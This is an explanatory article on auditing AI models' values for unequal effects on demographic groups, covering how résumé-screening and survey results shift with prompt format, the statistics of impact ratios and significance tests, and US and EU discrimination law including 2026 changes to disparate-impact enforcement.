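# Auditing the values of AI models for unequal effects on groups when the measurements change with the prompt

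## What it means to certify that a model's values do not disadvantage a group

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. Employers use such models to sort job applications, schools use them as tutors, and many people ask them for advice. Much of this work has no single right answer, so the output depends on what the model gives weight to. An audit of a model's values tests whether the priorities and opinions in its outputs leave people of some race, sex, religion, origin or class worse off than others. Auditors take their methods from opinion surveys, field experiments on discrimination and employment law. A problem that is milder in those fields is that a model's answers can change when the auditor asks the same question in another way, and the measured difference between groups can change with them.

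In *Beyond the Name*, a study of résumé screening, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. They varied the section on community work, activities and interests to hint at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or at none. Nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) judged the resulting 620 résumés, some of them in pairs. When the prompt forbade ties, the models selected minority candidates at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, far below the 0.80 that US agencies use as a rule of thumb for adverse impact. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of pairs as tied, and the gap disappeared. The gap was also small when the models scored résumés individually, with minority and Anglo versions differing by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

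Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious. Under forced choice the models mostly picked whichever candidate came first. They also preferred a résumé with the extra section to the same résumé without it, even when the section gave no hint of any group. These habits make forced verdicts poor evidence of merit, but they explain less well why minority candidates would lose, since picking the first candidate favours nobody if each pair runs in both orders. The models may still be somewhat sensitive to the group signal. The forced result also matters in practice. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) points out that many hiring systems do not let the model abstain, because the employer needs a ranking from which to take the top few. Applicants to such an employer are judged by the forced verdict. The results with and without forced choice can both be correct, each for the prompt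 that produced it.

### Values, outputs and formats

A model's *value orientation* is the pattern of priorities and opinions that its outputs express on questions where people reasonably differ. For example, a model expresses an orientation towards family if it rates family as "very important" on a survey question and advises a parent to move a meeting that clashes with a child's graduation. The definition concerns only outputs and leaves open whether the model believes anything. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) also judge values from responses in *Values in the Wild*, their study of Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude. They count as a value any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question.

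A *value-laden output* is an answer, score or decision that depends on such priorities and not only on facts. Career advice to a student is value-laden because it has to weigh financial security against personal fulfilment or the family's wishes. A score of 72 out of 100 for a job applicant is also value-laden, because someone or something has decided how much a gap in employment should lower the score. Such outputs are common. Huang and colleagues classed 44% of some 700,000 Claude conversations from one week of February 2025 as subjective in roughly this sense.

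*Prompt format* is every aspect of how an auditor asks a question that should not change its meaning, including the wording, the order of the options, the answer scale, and whether the model is asked to rate or rank. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, made typical format changes. They reversed the labels on a survey question so that "Very important" stood beside D instead of A, replaced the letters with digits, and began the model's reply for it with a few words of assent. *Format instability* is the change in a measured result that the prompt format alone causes. If a model picks "very important" under label A but "not very important" once the labels are reversed, the auditor has measured an effect of the labels.

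The word "should" in the definition of prompt format is open to dispute, because a question that allows a tie arguably differs in substance from one that does not. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats a change of answer format as a possible change in what is measured, and so compares only wordings that keep the task and answer format fixed. This caution mattered in a multiple-choice knowledge test, where four acceptable wordings and their interactions accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the result. A fifth wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies ended before reaching an answer. Had Messing kept that wording and marked those replies wrong, the share would have risen to 70%.

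A looser rule is enough for comparisons between groups. A format may legitimately change how many candidates a model selects or how high it scores them, but it should not change whether one group comes out behind another when the applications are otherwise the same. Under this rule, the tie option and the choice between rating and ranking both count as part of the format.

### Views, decisions and help

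A *group gap* is a difference between two demographic groups in how a model treats them or how closely it matches their views. The term covers three different disadvantages, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

A model's answers may match the views of some groups better than those of others. People in the other groups who ask the model for advice then get answers based on someone else's priorities. To measure this, an auditor needs survey answers from real people and the model's answers to the same questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models with the 50,116 respondents of the European Social Survey. Its *alignment score* for one question is 1 − |a − m| / R, where a is the person's answer, m is the model's answer, and R is the number of options. A person who answers 2 on a six-option question where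 the model answers 5 scores 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. A person's score is the average over all questions, and a group's score is the average over its members. Richer and better-educated respondents scored higher, and Muslims scored lowest of all the social groups.

It is harder to say whether such a gap wrongs the group. Wightman and colleagues suggest that part of it may come from questions about gender equality and same-sex couples, on which most models either refuse to answer or support equal rights. A developer could close that part of the gap only by having the model give up the position or decline to state it. An alignment score measures how far a model is from a group's views, not whether it should be closer.

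To audit decisions such as who gets a job interview or a loan, the auditor needs a *paired-application experiment*, in which otherwise identical applications differ only in a signal of group membership. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) reports one from Singapore with 18 models and 4,100 résumés. It is a useful check on the Sydney case because it also used both head-to-head comparison and separate scoring, and it allowed ties in the comparison. The average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups was about the same in both formats, between 0.063 and 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, and résumés with Indian and Malay markers tended to rank low in each. A gap can therefore persist when the format changes, but comparison can also enlarge an existing difference. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), small differences in how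 models judged writers of African American and of standard American English grew when the models judged the two together.

The direction of a gap may depend on which decision the auditor looks at. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on identical résumés under male and female names. The models were more likely to hire the woman and rated her as better qualified, but they recommended lower pay for her. An audit of hiring alone would have found no disadvantage to women.

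The remaining possibility is that the model helps some groups less well. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes these quality-of-service harms as disparities in how useful a model is to people from different sociodemographic groups. The right measurement holds the task fixed, varies what the model learns about the user, and grades the replies. In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) had five models tutor the same simulated pupil on the same science and mathematics questions, changing only a line that described the pupil. They scored whether the tutor spotted mistakes, gave the answer away too early or offered a next step. Cues about first language and immigration produced larger gaps than cues about gender or family income. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and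 Kabbara (2026) found that models answered factual questions less accurately and refused more often for users with weaker English, less education or origins outside the United States. Deciding to refuse, or to simplify for a user who seems less educated, is a value-laden choice even when the question is factual.

Auditors are better equipped for some parts of this work than for others. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of existing measures, counted 198 that bear on allocative harm, meaning harm from how a system distributes resources and opportunities. It also found that largely the same measures of disparity are used for quite different harms. Auditors calculate a gap between groups in much the same way whatever they are comparing, so a report that gives only the number, without saying what was compared, is easy to misread.

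### Rates, ratios and error

Most audits of decisions report an *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants whom the system selects. If a model shortlists 60 of 200 applicants from one group and 48 of 200 from another, the selection rates are 0.30 and 0.24, and the second group's impact ratio is 0.80.

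The ratio depends on the format of the comparison as well as on any bias in the model. In a head-to-head contest with no ties, the two win rates add up to one, so a ratio of 0.39 means that one side wins about 28 contests in 100 and the other wins 72. Even a split of 44 to 56 puts the ratio below 0.80. But if 94 contests in 100 end in a tie, and each tie counts as half a win for both sides, the ratio is 47 to 53, or 0.89, even when the same side wins all six remaining contests. A model with a slight but consistent preference could therefore fail in one format and pass in the other.

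Any ratio computed from a limited number of applications also depends partly on chance. *Sampling error* is the error that comes from testing these applications and not others, or from variation in the model's responses to the same prompt. A *confidence interval* expresses this error as a range. If auditors compute 95% intervals by a sound method, then over many audits 95% of the intervals will contain the true value. For the 48 and 60 shortlisted applicants above, the interval for the ratio runs from about 0.58 to 1.11, which is compatible with serious disadvantage and with none. With 20,000 applicants in each group and the same rates, it narrows to between 0.77 and 0.83.

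The width of the interval falls with the square root of the number of observations. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) shows this with five models that ranked job applications in sets of four, under names that signalled race. With 150 sets, the difference between Black and White names was 0.022 rank positions, with an interval from −0.090 to 0.134. With 750 sets, the interval ran from −0.044 to 0.060, a little under half as wide.

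*Instrument error* comes from the measuring device: the wording, the answer scale, the order of the candidates, or the second model that auditors often use as a judge to grade replies. Testing more applications does not reduce it. If the impact ratio is 0.80 in one format and would be 0.95 in another, testing 20,000 applicants in the first format gives a narrow interval around 0.80 and no sign that the other format would give a different result. Messing measured the effect on comparisons of chatbot answers, taking the average over three judge models and five wordings as the true value. Intervals from a single judge and a single wording did reasonably well with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time because they had narrowed around the result of one configuration.

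An auditor can reduce instrument error by varying the instrument. Suppose a group gap varies between equally good wordings with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. An estimate from one wording then has an error of about 4 points, however many applications the auditor tests, while an average over 16 wordings drawn at random has an error of about 1 point. The auditor first has to separate the effect of wording from the variation between identical calls. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) found that three equivalent wordings changed an average of 10.5% of the answers in their test, while three identical calls changed 6.3%. A good part of what looks like format instability may therefore be noise that would appear even if the wording stayed the same. Other parts of the instrument can also matter more than wording. In one safety benchmark, Messing traced less than 0.5% of the variance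 to wording and 43.8% to the choice of judge.

### Who audits, and what a certificate asserts

Four parties may carry out an audit. The developer trains the model and can test it in any format before release, but does not know what prompts employers will write. The deployer, such as an employer or a bank, knows its own prompt and applicants but usually has no say over changes to the model. An outside auditor has whatever access the developer or deployer grants, or the same access as any paying customer. A regulator may run tests itself or require others to commission them, as New York City does for automated hiring tools under Local Law 144.

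It matters who picks the format, because when results vary by format, a party with an interest in the outcome can try several and report the most favorable result. Messing calculated how much this kind of selection can raise a score on a public leaderboard for chatbots. A developer who enters 27 variants of a model and publishes only the best can expect to gain 56 rating points with one judge and one wording, and 32 points when the score is averaged over three judges and five wordings. A party that wants a model to pass a bias audit has the same incentive to report selectively.

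A *certificate* is an auditor's statement that a system meets a stated standard, under stated conditions and for a stated period. The claim "This model is unbiased" includes none of these. A usable certificate might read: "From March to May, this version of the model selected applicants with names typical of each listed group at no less than 0.90 times the rate of the most favoured group, at 95% confidence. The model was called with this employer's ranking prompt, with ties allowed and candidates in random order." This certificate would not cover a bank that uses the same model to score loans, or the same employer after it changes the prompt.

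Vohra and Ravikiran write, "An audit certifies the interface and wording it tests." None of their 36 planned comparisons in hiring, lending and medical triage showed a group gap that survived correction for the number of tests. But only the hiring data were sufficient to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one an earlier study of charitable aid had reported. In lending and triage, a penalty of that size could have gone undetected. Vohra and Ravikiran warn against reading their result as a certificate of fairness.

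## The statistical tests that discrimination law uses

Auditors who certify that a system meets a stated standard for decisions about jobs usually take that standard from US employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, but does not list class. Claimants can allege disparate treatment or disparate impact. *Disparate treatment* is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and the claimant has to prove intent. *Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral practice falls more heavily on one protected group, whatever the employer intended.

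An employer who runs every application through the same prompt usually doesn't intend to treat applicants differently by race, so most complaints about the model's priorities would allege disparate impact. The case is harder when a model scores an identical résumé lower under an Indian name, because the model is responding to a signal of origin, but it is debatable whether an employer who didn't know this intended to discriminate.

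### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

Disparate-impact doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for the better jobs at its power station in North Carolina. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the work. It held that Title VII also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, argues for narrowing the doctrine but gives much the same account of the holding.

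In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court limited what a claimant could prove with numbers alone. At an Alaskan salmon cannery, most workers on the canning line were nonwhite and most of the others were white. The Court held that this contrast was not enough to make a case. Claimants had to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity, because the Court reasoned that employers liable for raw imbalances would have little choice but to hire by quota. The Court also required the claimant to persuade the judge that the employer's business reason was inadequate. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress reversed the rule about business reasons but kept the requirement to identify a practice.

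Under the 1991 Act the claimant first shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less impact.

When an employer uses a language model, it is not obvious what the particular practice is. Nobody can say which of the model's billions of parameters lowered an applicant's score, and the employer's prompt may matter as much as the model. Under the Act, a court may treat a decision process as one practice if the claimant shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. A claimant could therefore plausibly challenge the model and the prompt together.

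The prompt matters again at the third step, because another prompt format is an alternative practice that is easy to adopt. In the Sydney résumé experiment, allowing ties alone removed the gap. An employer who needs only a rough first sift would struggle to explain why it didn't allow ties, but one who needs a ranking would have a reason not to.

### How large a disparity has to be

Congress never set a numerical threshold. The best-known one, an impact ratio of 0.80, comes from the *four-fifths rule* in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the guidelines in 1978 together with the Departments of Labor and Justice and the Civil Service Commission.

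The agencies allowed exceptions to the rule. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. The agencies' 1979 questions and answers give the example of an employer who rejects anyone with an arrest record. If this excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of others, the selection rates are 90% and 96%, and their ratio of 0.94 satisfies the rule. Yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected, and the agencies would have found adverse impact. The apparent size of a disparity can therefore depend on whether the ratio compares selection rates or rejection rates.

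The courts' other test, which measures a disparity in standard deviations, came from two 1977 cases. *Castaneda v. Partida* concerned grand juries in a Texas county where 79.1% of the population was Mexican American. Over eleven years, 339 of the 870 people summoned were Mexican American. Random drawing would have produced about 688 on average (0.791 × 870). The standard deviation, which measures how far such a count typically strays by chance, is √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12, so the shortfall of 349 people was about 29 standard deviations. In a footnote, the Court said that with samples this large, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random. Chance alone produces a gap of at least two standard deviations about one time in 20 and a gap of at least three about one time in 370.

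*Hazelwood School District v. United States* applied the test to hiring and exposed a weakness in it, because the same hiring record could pass or fail depending on which labor market was used for comparison. A school district outside St. Louis had hired 405 teachers over two years, 15 of them Black. In the surrounding county without the city, 5.7% of qualified teachers were Black, so the expected number was 23 and the shortfall was 1.7 standard deviations. With the city included, 15.4% were Black, so the expected number was 62 and the shortfall was 6.5 standard deviations. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide which labor market was right. An auditor faces a similar problem, since the choice of prompt is made before any calculation and can determine whether a model passes.

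Both cases concerned intentional discrimination. The courts asked whether chance could explain the numbers, because if it could not, somebody had probably been choosing by race. Courts later applied the same test to disparate impact, where it is more natural to ask how much harm a practice does.

### When the two tests disagree

To compare the selection rates of two groups, analysts divide the difference between the rates by its standard error:

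z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A z above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level, and courts round this figure to "two standard deviations". For very small groups, analysts use Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly.

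| First group selected | Second group selected | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | Fails | p = 0.66, not significant |
| 60 of 200 | 45 of 200 | 0.75 | Fails | z = 1.7, not significant |
| 300 of 1,000 | 225 of 1,000 | 0.75 | Fails | z = 3.8, significant |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,700 of 10,000 | 0.94 | Passes | z = 4.2, significant |

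In the smallest case, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 people out of 20. Of these, 63,504 (34%) are even splits, with five people from each group. Every other outcome is at least as lopsided as six against four, so the probability of a gap at least this large by chance is 66%. An entirely fair process would therefore often produce a ratio of 0.67, even though that ratio looks bad.

In the largest case the rates are 50% and 47%. The combined rate is 0.485 and the standard error is about 0.0071, so the gap of 0.03 gives a z of about 4.2. A fair process would produce a gap at least this large about twice in 100,000 attempts. The gap is almost certainly real, but it is small, at three people in every hundred.

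The tests give different results because they measure different things. The ratio estimates the size of the gap, regardless of how much evidence there is for it. The z value depends on both the size of the gap and the amount of evidence, so if the rates stay constant, it grows with the square root of the number of applicants. The second and third rows of the table differ only in the number of people, but the result goes from inconclusive to overwhelming. An employer has little control over how many people apply, but an auditor who sends invented applications to a model can send as many as the budget allows. The auditor can therefore make almost any gap statistically significant, which matters for how to state the results.

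An audit that reports only one of the two numbers therefore leaves out relevant information. Courts have not agreed on which number should prevail, and many consider both. In 2023 the EEOC applied the framework to hiring software in a technical assistance document, *Select Issues*, which it removed from its website in January 2025.

### Validity and reliability

Once a procedure has an adverse impact, the Guidelines require the employer to *validate* it, which means giving evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. The evidence can take three forms. A criterion-related study shows that scores correlate with work behavior, for example that the applicants a model rated highest later made the most sales. A content study shows that the procedure samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. A construct study shows that the procedure measures a characteristic that matters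 for the job, such as conscientiousness. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study alone.

Under one of these items, employers must report any statistical adjustment they have made for imperfect reliability. *Reliability* is the degree to which an instrument gives the same people the same scores on repeated use, and testers usually express it as the correlation between the two sets of scores. Unreliable scores predict job performance less well. If the measure of performance contains no error, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability. For example, if error-free scores would correlate with performance at 0.50 and the reliability is 0.64, the employer will observe a correlation of 0.50 × 0.8, or 0.40. For content studies, the Guidelines also ask employers to estimate reliability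 whenever feasible.

This is the closest US employment law comes to addressing format instability, and it is not very close. A reliability coefficient detects noise that shuffles individuals, but it barely registers a change that moves a whole group. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, two groups each make up half of the applicants, and the first wording of the prompt produces no gap between them. A second wording lowers the score of every member of one group by 3 points and leaves the other group's scores unchanged. The two sets of scores still correlate at 0.99, which is very high reliability for a test. But if the employer interviews the top 10% under the second wording, it selects 12.6% of one group and 7.4% of the other, and the impact ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.59.

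A less well-known provision of the Guidelines is more useful here. Evidence that justifies using a procedure as a pass-or-fail screen may not be enough to justify using it to rank candidates. If ranking has the greater adverse impact, the employer needs evidence that supports ranking. The drafters had written tests in mind, where an employer could either set a pass mark or hire from the top of the list down. If the provision were applied to language models, an employer who forces a model to rank candidates could not justify the ranking with a study of the scores it gives them one at a time. In the Sydney experiment, forced choice did have the greater adverse impact.

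### The European test

European Union law prohibits much of the same conduct but sets no numerical threshold. Under the race equality directive of 2000, *indirect discrimination* occurs where an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of a given racial or ethnic origin "at a particular disadvantage" compared with others. The employer has a defense if the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Other directives use nearly the same wording for sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none.

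*Seymour-Smith* (1999) shows how much this leaves to judgment. British employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met. The ratio is 0.89, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The Court of Justice thought the figures did not, on their face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women qualified. It added that a smaller gap might be enough if it persisted over a long period, and left the decision to the British courts. A majority of the House of Lords then found the gap large enough to need justification, but the government won because it had justified the requirement. In *CHEZ* (2015), a case about electricity meters hung out of reach in a mainly Roma district, the Court of Justice held that a particular disadvantage need not be serious or obvious.

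The Court also asks whether the figures cover enough people and whether they reflect "purely fortuitous or short-term phenomena". An employer could argue that a gap which disappears when someone rewords the prompt is fortuitous in this sense. The applicant could answer that the employer used only one wording, on everybody. The phrase "would put" supports using experiments, because a claimant does not have to wait until a practice has harmed a large number of real people. Because the test is flexible, auditors cannot treat any measured ratio as guaranteed to be safe.

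### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

In the United States, a 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop using the disparate impact doctrine in their enforcement work, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional.

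The Office's argument starts from the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which the Supreme Court has long read as forbidding intentional discrimination but not unequal results. It says that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear liability will watch their racial numbers and adjust decisions to improve them. The Office considers such adjustments racial discrimination, and concludes that the government, which may not discriminate by race, may not press private employers to do so.

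Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, held promotion exams on which Black and Hispanic candidates passed at roughly half the rate of white candidates. Fearing a disparate impact suit, the city threw out the results, and firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them, holding that an employer who discards results because of race commits disparate treatment unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping them would have led to disparate impact liability. A statistical disparity alone does not meet that standard, even when the ratio of pass rates is far below four-fifths.

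Under *Ricci*, an employer whose audit reveals a racial gap after a model has ranked real applicants cannot safely discard the ranking for that reason alone. The 1991 Act separately forbids adjusting test scores by race. The *Ricci* majority left employers free to consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. That freedom seems to cover choosing a prompt format before any applications arrive. The Office of Legal Counsel may disagree, because it regards even race-neutral steps as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer could be liable for replacing a prompt because it put Black applicants at a disadvantage.

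The Office would not strike the disparate impact provisions from the statute. It proposes to read them as a way of detecting hidden intent, and it borrows this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court confined part of the Voting Rights Act to cases that support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. This requires three corrections to the usual test:

- Business necessity becomes a low bar. Selection procedures are presumptively job-related, and an employer has to show only that a practice is a rational or helpful way of serving a valid business purpose.
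- Claimants must prove, from the first pleading onwards, that the particular practice caused the disparity and that outside factors or the employer's other practices did not.
- Claimants must also prove that an available alternative would have less impact and work equally well, counting cost and other burdens. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer prevails.

For a language model that screens résumés, the first correction would probably decide most cases. An employer could say the ranking helps narrow down applications without showing that it predicts performance. The third correction would weaken the argument from prompt formats, because an employer could nearly always dispute whether a ranking with ties works as well as one without.

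Lawyers disagree about which federal agencies the opinion binds. The National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all of them, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, which had asked for it. At least one agency other than the EEOC has followed it. Nobody suggests that it binds the courts, the states or private claimants.

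### The critics' replies

Critics argue that the established three-step test does not punish disparities as such. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) stresses that an employer with a job-related practice wins unless there is a less harmful alternative. If the test already protects such employers, they have much less reason to hire by quota. Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the Office has mischaracterized how the standard of proof works and misconstrued the statute's text and purpose, according to the abstract of their essay in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

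Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes a longer rebuttal by former EEOC officials, including two former chairs. The officials point out that since 1964 Title VII has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, words that do not mention motive. They object that the opinion relies on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing electoral districts. They also warn that the opinion would give employers wide latitude to use AI screening tools without validating them against job requirements.

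The critics have the stronger argument about the statute. Congress wrote the three steps into law in 1991 and declared that it was codifying business necessity as the Court had understood it before *Wards Cove*. "Necessity" normally means more than being rational or helpful. The Act also lets a claimant win at the second step, without proposing an alternative, if the employer cannot justify the practice. The Office instead requires every claimant to prove an alternative.

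The constitutional question is more open, and the majority in *Ricci* expressly declined to decide it. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims in housing but warned that basing liability on a statistical disparity alone would raise serious constitutional questions. The Office can fairly cite that warning, but it is harder to show that the existing three steps fail to account for it. The Office also offers little evidence of how often employers respond to the law by selecting on race. Legal scholars and attorneys told Bloomberg Government that they see the Office's opinion as groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to revisit *Griggs*. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that the Court is due to hear a disparate impact case that could affect employment law.

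Private claimants can still sue under Title VII, and state and local agencies can enforce their own laws, some of which are stricter. New York City's audit law for automated hiring tools, for example, does not depend on the EEOC.

### How far the rescission of the Guidelines has gone

Federal agencies are removing the Guidelines from their regulations one by one. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which succeeded the Civil Service Commission as the manager of federal hiring, removed them to conform with the June opinion, according to its announcement. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the change took effect on July 31 and predicts a limited effect on private employers.

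The Labor Department followed on August 21 with a final rule that took effect on October 26. HR Daily Advisor reports that this rule eliminated the department's only regulations containing the Guidelines. The department acted for a different reason. The rule rescinds regulations for federal contractors because the president had revoked the executive order they were based on (Federal Register, 2026).

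The EEOC's own copy matters most to private employers, and the commission plans to rescind it in two parts. The interpretive part, which includes the four-fifths rule and the validation standards, is on a fast track without public comment. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists final action as planned for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The requirement to keep records of selection by race, sex and ethnicity is on a slower track that includes public comment. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC sent its planned rescission to the White House for review in October. Later that month, the EEOC rescinded its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records with immediate effect. As of early December 2026, there was no news of a final rule on the Guidelines.

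If the rescission goes through, employers will still have to prove business necessity when a claimant shows a disparate impact, but they will lose the officially approved method of proving it. According to the National Law Review, it is an open question whether courts will keep treating the validation principles as persuasive. They may well do so, since the principles draw on decades of testing science and Supreme Court precedent. The four-fifths rule has less science behind it. An auditor can still compare an impact ratio with 0.80, but a certificate that calls that threshold the federal standard may soon be out of date.

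## How far questionnaire measures of values move with the prompt

The legal tests apply to decisions. Researchers usually measure the priorities behind those decisions by giving the model a questionnaire written for people. A common choice is the World Values Survey, which has asked people about subjects such as family, religion and politics since 1981. This method is inexpensive and allows direct comparison with human answers, but the result can change when the researcher reorders the options or lets the model write an explanation before it chooses.

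### From a survey item to a score

The researcher starts with an item, such as "Indicate how important family is in your life", and its answer scale, which might have four options from "very important" to "not at all important". Some items make little sense for a model. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, kept 143 items after leaving out questions about income, health and personal experience, and replaced "your life" with "human life" so that models would refuse less often.

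The item then goes into a template, which adds an instruction, labels for the options and a place for the answer. Shen and colleagues put 206 items from the same survey into three templates. One contained only an instruction, another also included the opening words of the reply, and the third had a worked example about which animal lives in water.

Next, the researcher decides how the model produces its answer. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Under *greedy decoding* it outputs the most probable token. Under *sampling* it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* determines how often less likely tokens come up. Suppose a model gives options 1 to 4 probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. Greedy decoding returns option 1 every time, while the average of many samples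 at temperature 1 is 1.65. A few samples are not enough to show the spread. Shen and colleagues calculate that an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at a temperature of 0.7.

Researchers commonly read the answer in one of three ways. They compare the probabilities of the labels "A", "B", "C" and "D", compare the probabilities of whole answers such as "A. Very important", or let the model write and extract the choice from its text. Full probabilities aren't available for many commercial models, so researchers can use only the text. Some models put most of the probability on an "A" with a space in front of it, which is a different token from "A" alone. Shen and colleagues found that reading the wrong token could change more than half of the answers.

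Finally, a scoring rule turns the answers into a position. The Political Compass Test, an online quiz used in many studies of models, has 62 propositions with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10. The scoring formula is secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting weights to the results. Under their reconstruction, a model that ignores the propositions and always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores about 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which makes it look clearly authoritarian.

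### Forced choices and free answers

In 2024, Röttger and colleagues showed that models answered the Political Compass Test differently when they had to pick an option than when they could respond freely. The answers also depended on how the prompt forced a choice, according to *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026). This was a problem for the field because most questionnaire studies force a choice, while people who ask a chatbot about politics rarely give it a list of options.

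Later work has found the same problem. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, collected posts by politicians from 23 countries. Each model answered five multiple-choice questions about its stance on a post, then wrote a reply to it and a comment to share it with. A second model classified the two texts. In 2,000 cases with Google's Gemma 3 12B, at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed 73% of the time, but the reply and the comment also expressed that stance in only 49% of those cases.

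Two annotators then examined 30 conflicting cases (90 responses) and found only three errors by the classifying model. Of the responses, 22 took a weak or heavily qualified stance, nine cited a lack of context, five were refusals, and ten addressed a side issue. Many of the conflicts therefore seem to arise when the classifying model has to label a hedged opinion. They are still a problem for an auditor who reports only the label.

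Debevc and colleagues had models write a free answer to each proposition and then pick the option that matched it. Where the free answer stated an explicit stance, the chosen option agreed with it 95% of the time, so errors in this step were rare. Compared with direct multiple choice, ordinary chat answers moved the average position 0.65 points left and 0.72 points in the libertarian direction, though chance could explain shifts of that size. In reasoning mode, the shifts grew to 1.91 and 1.54 points. These are rough estimates, because only 12 prompt set-ups per model matched exactly.

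### Which changes move the answers most

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of seven kinds of format change on answers to factual and value questions. It tests models from four families on three factual tests and three sets of value questions, including the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. It measures consistency as the share of prompt variants that produce the model's most common answer to a question. If eight of ten variants produce "agree", the consistency is 0.8.

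| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Value questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout, such as spacing and separators | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase of the instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
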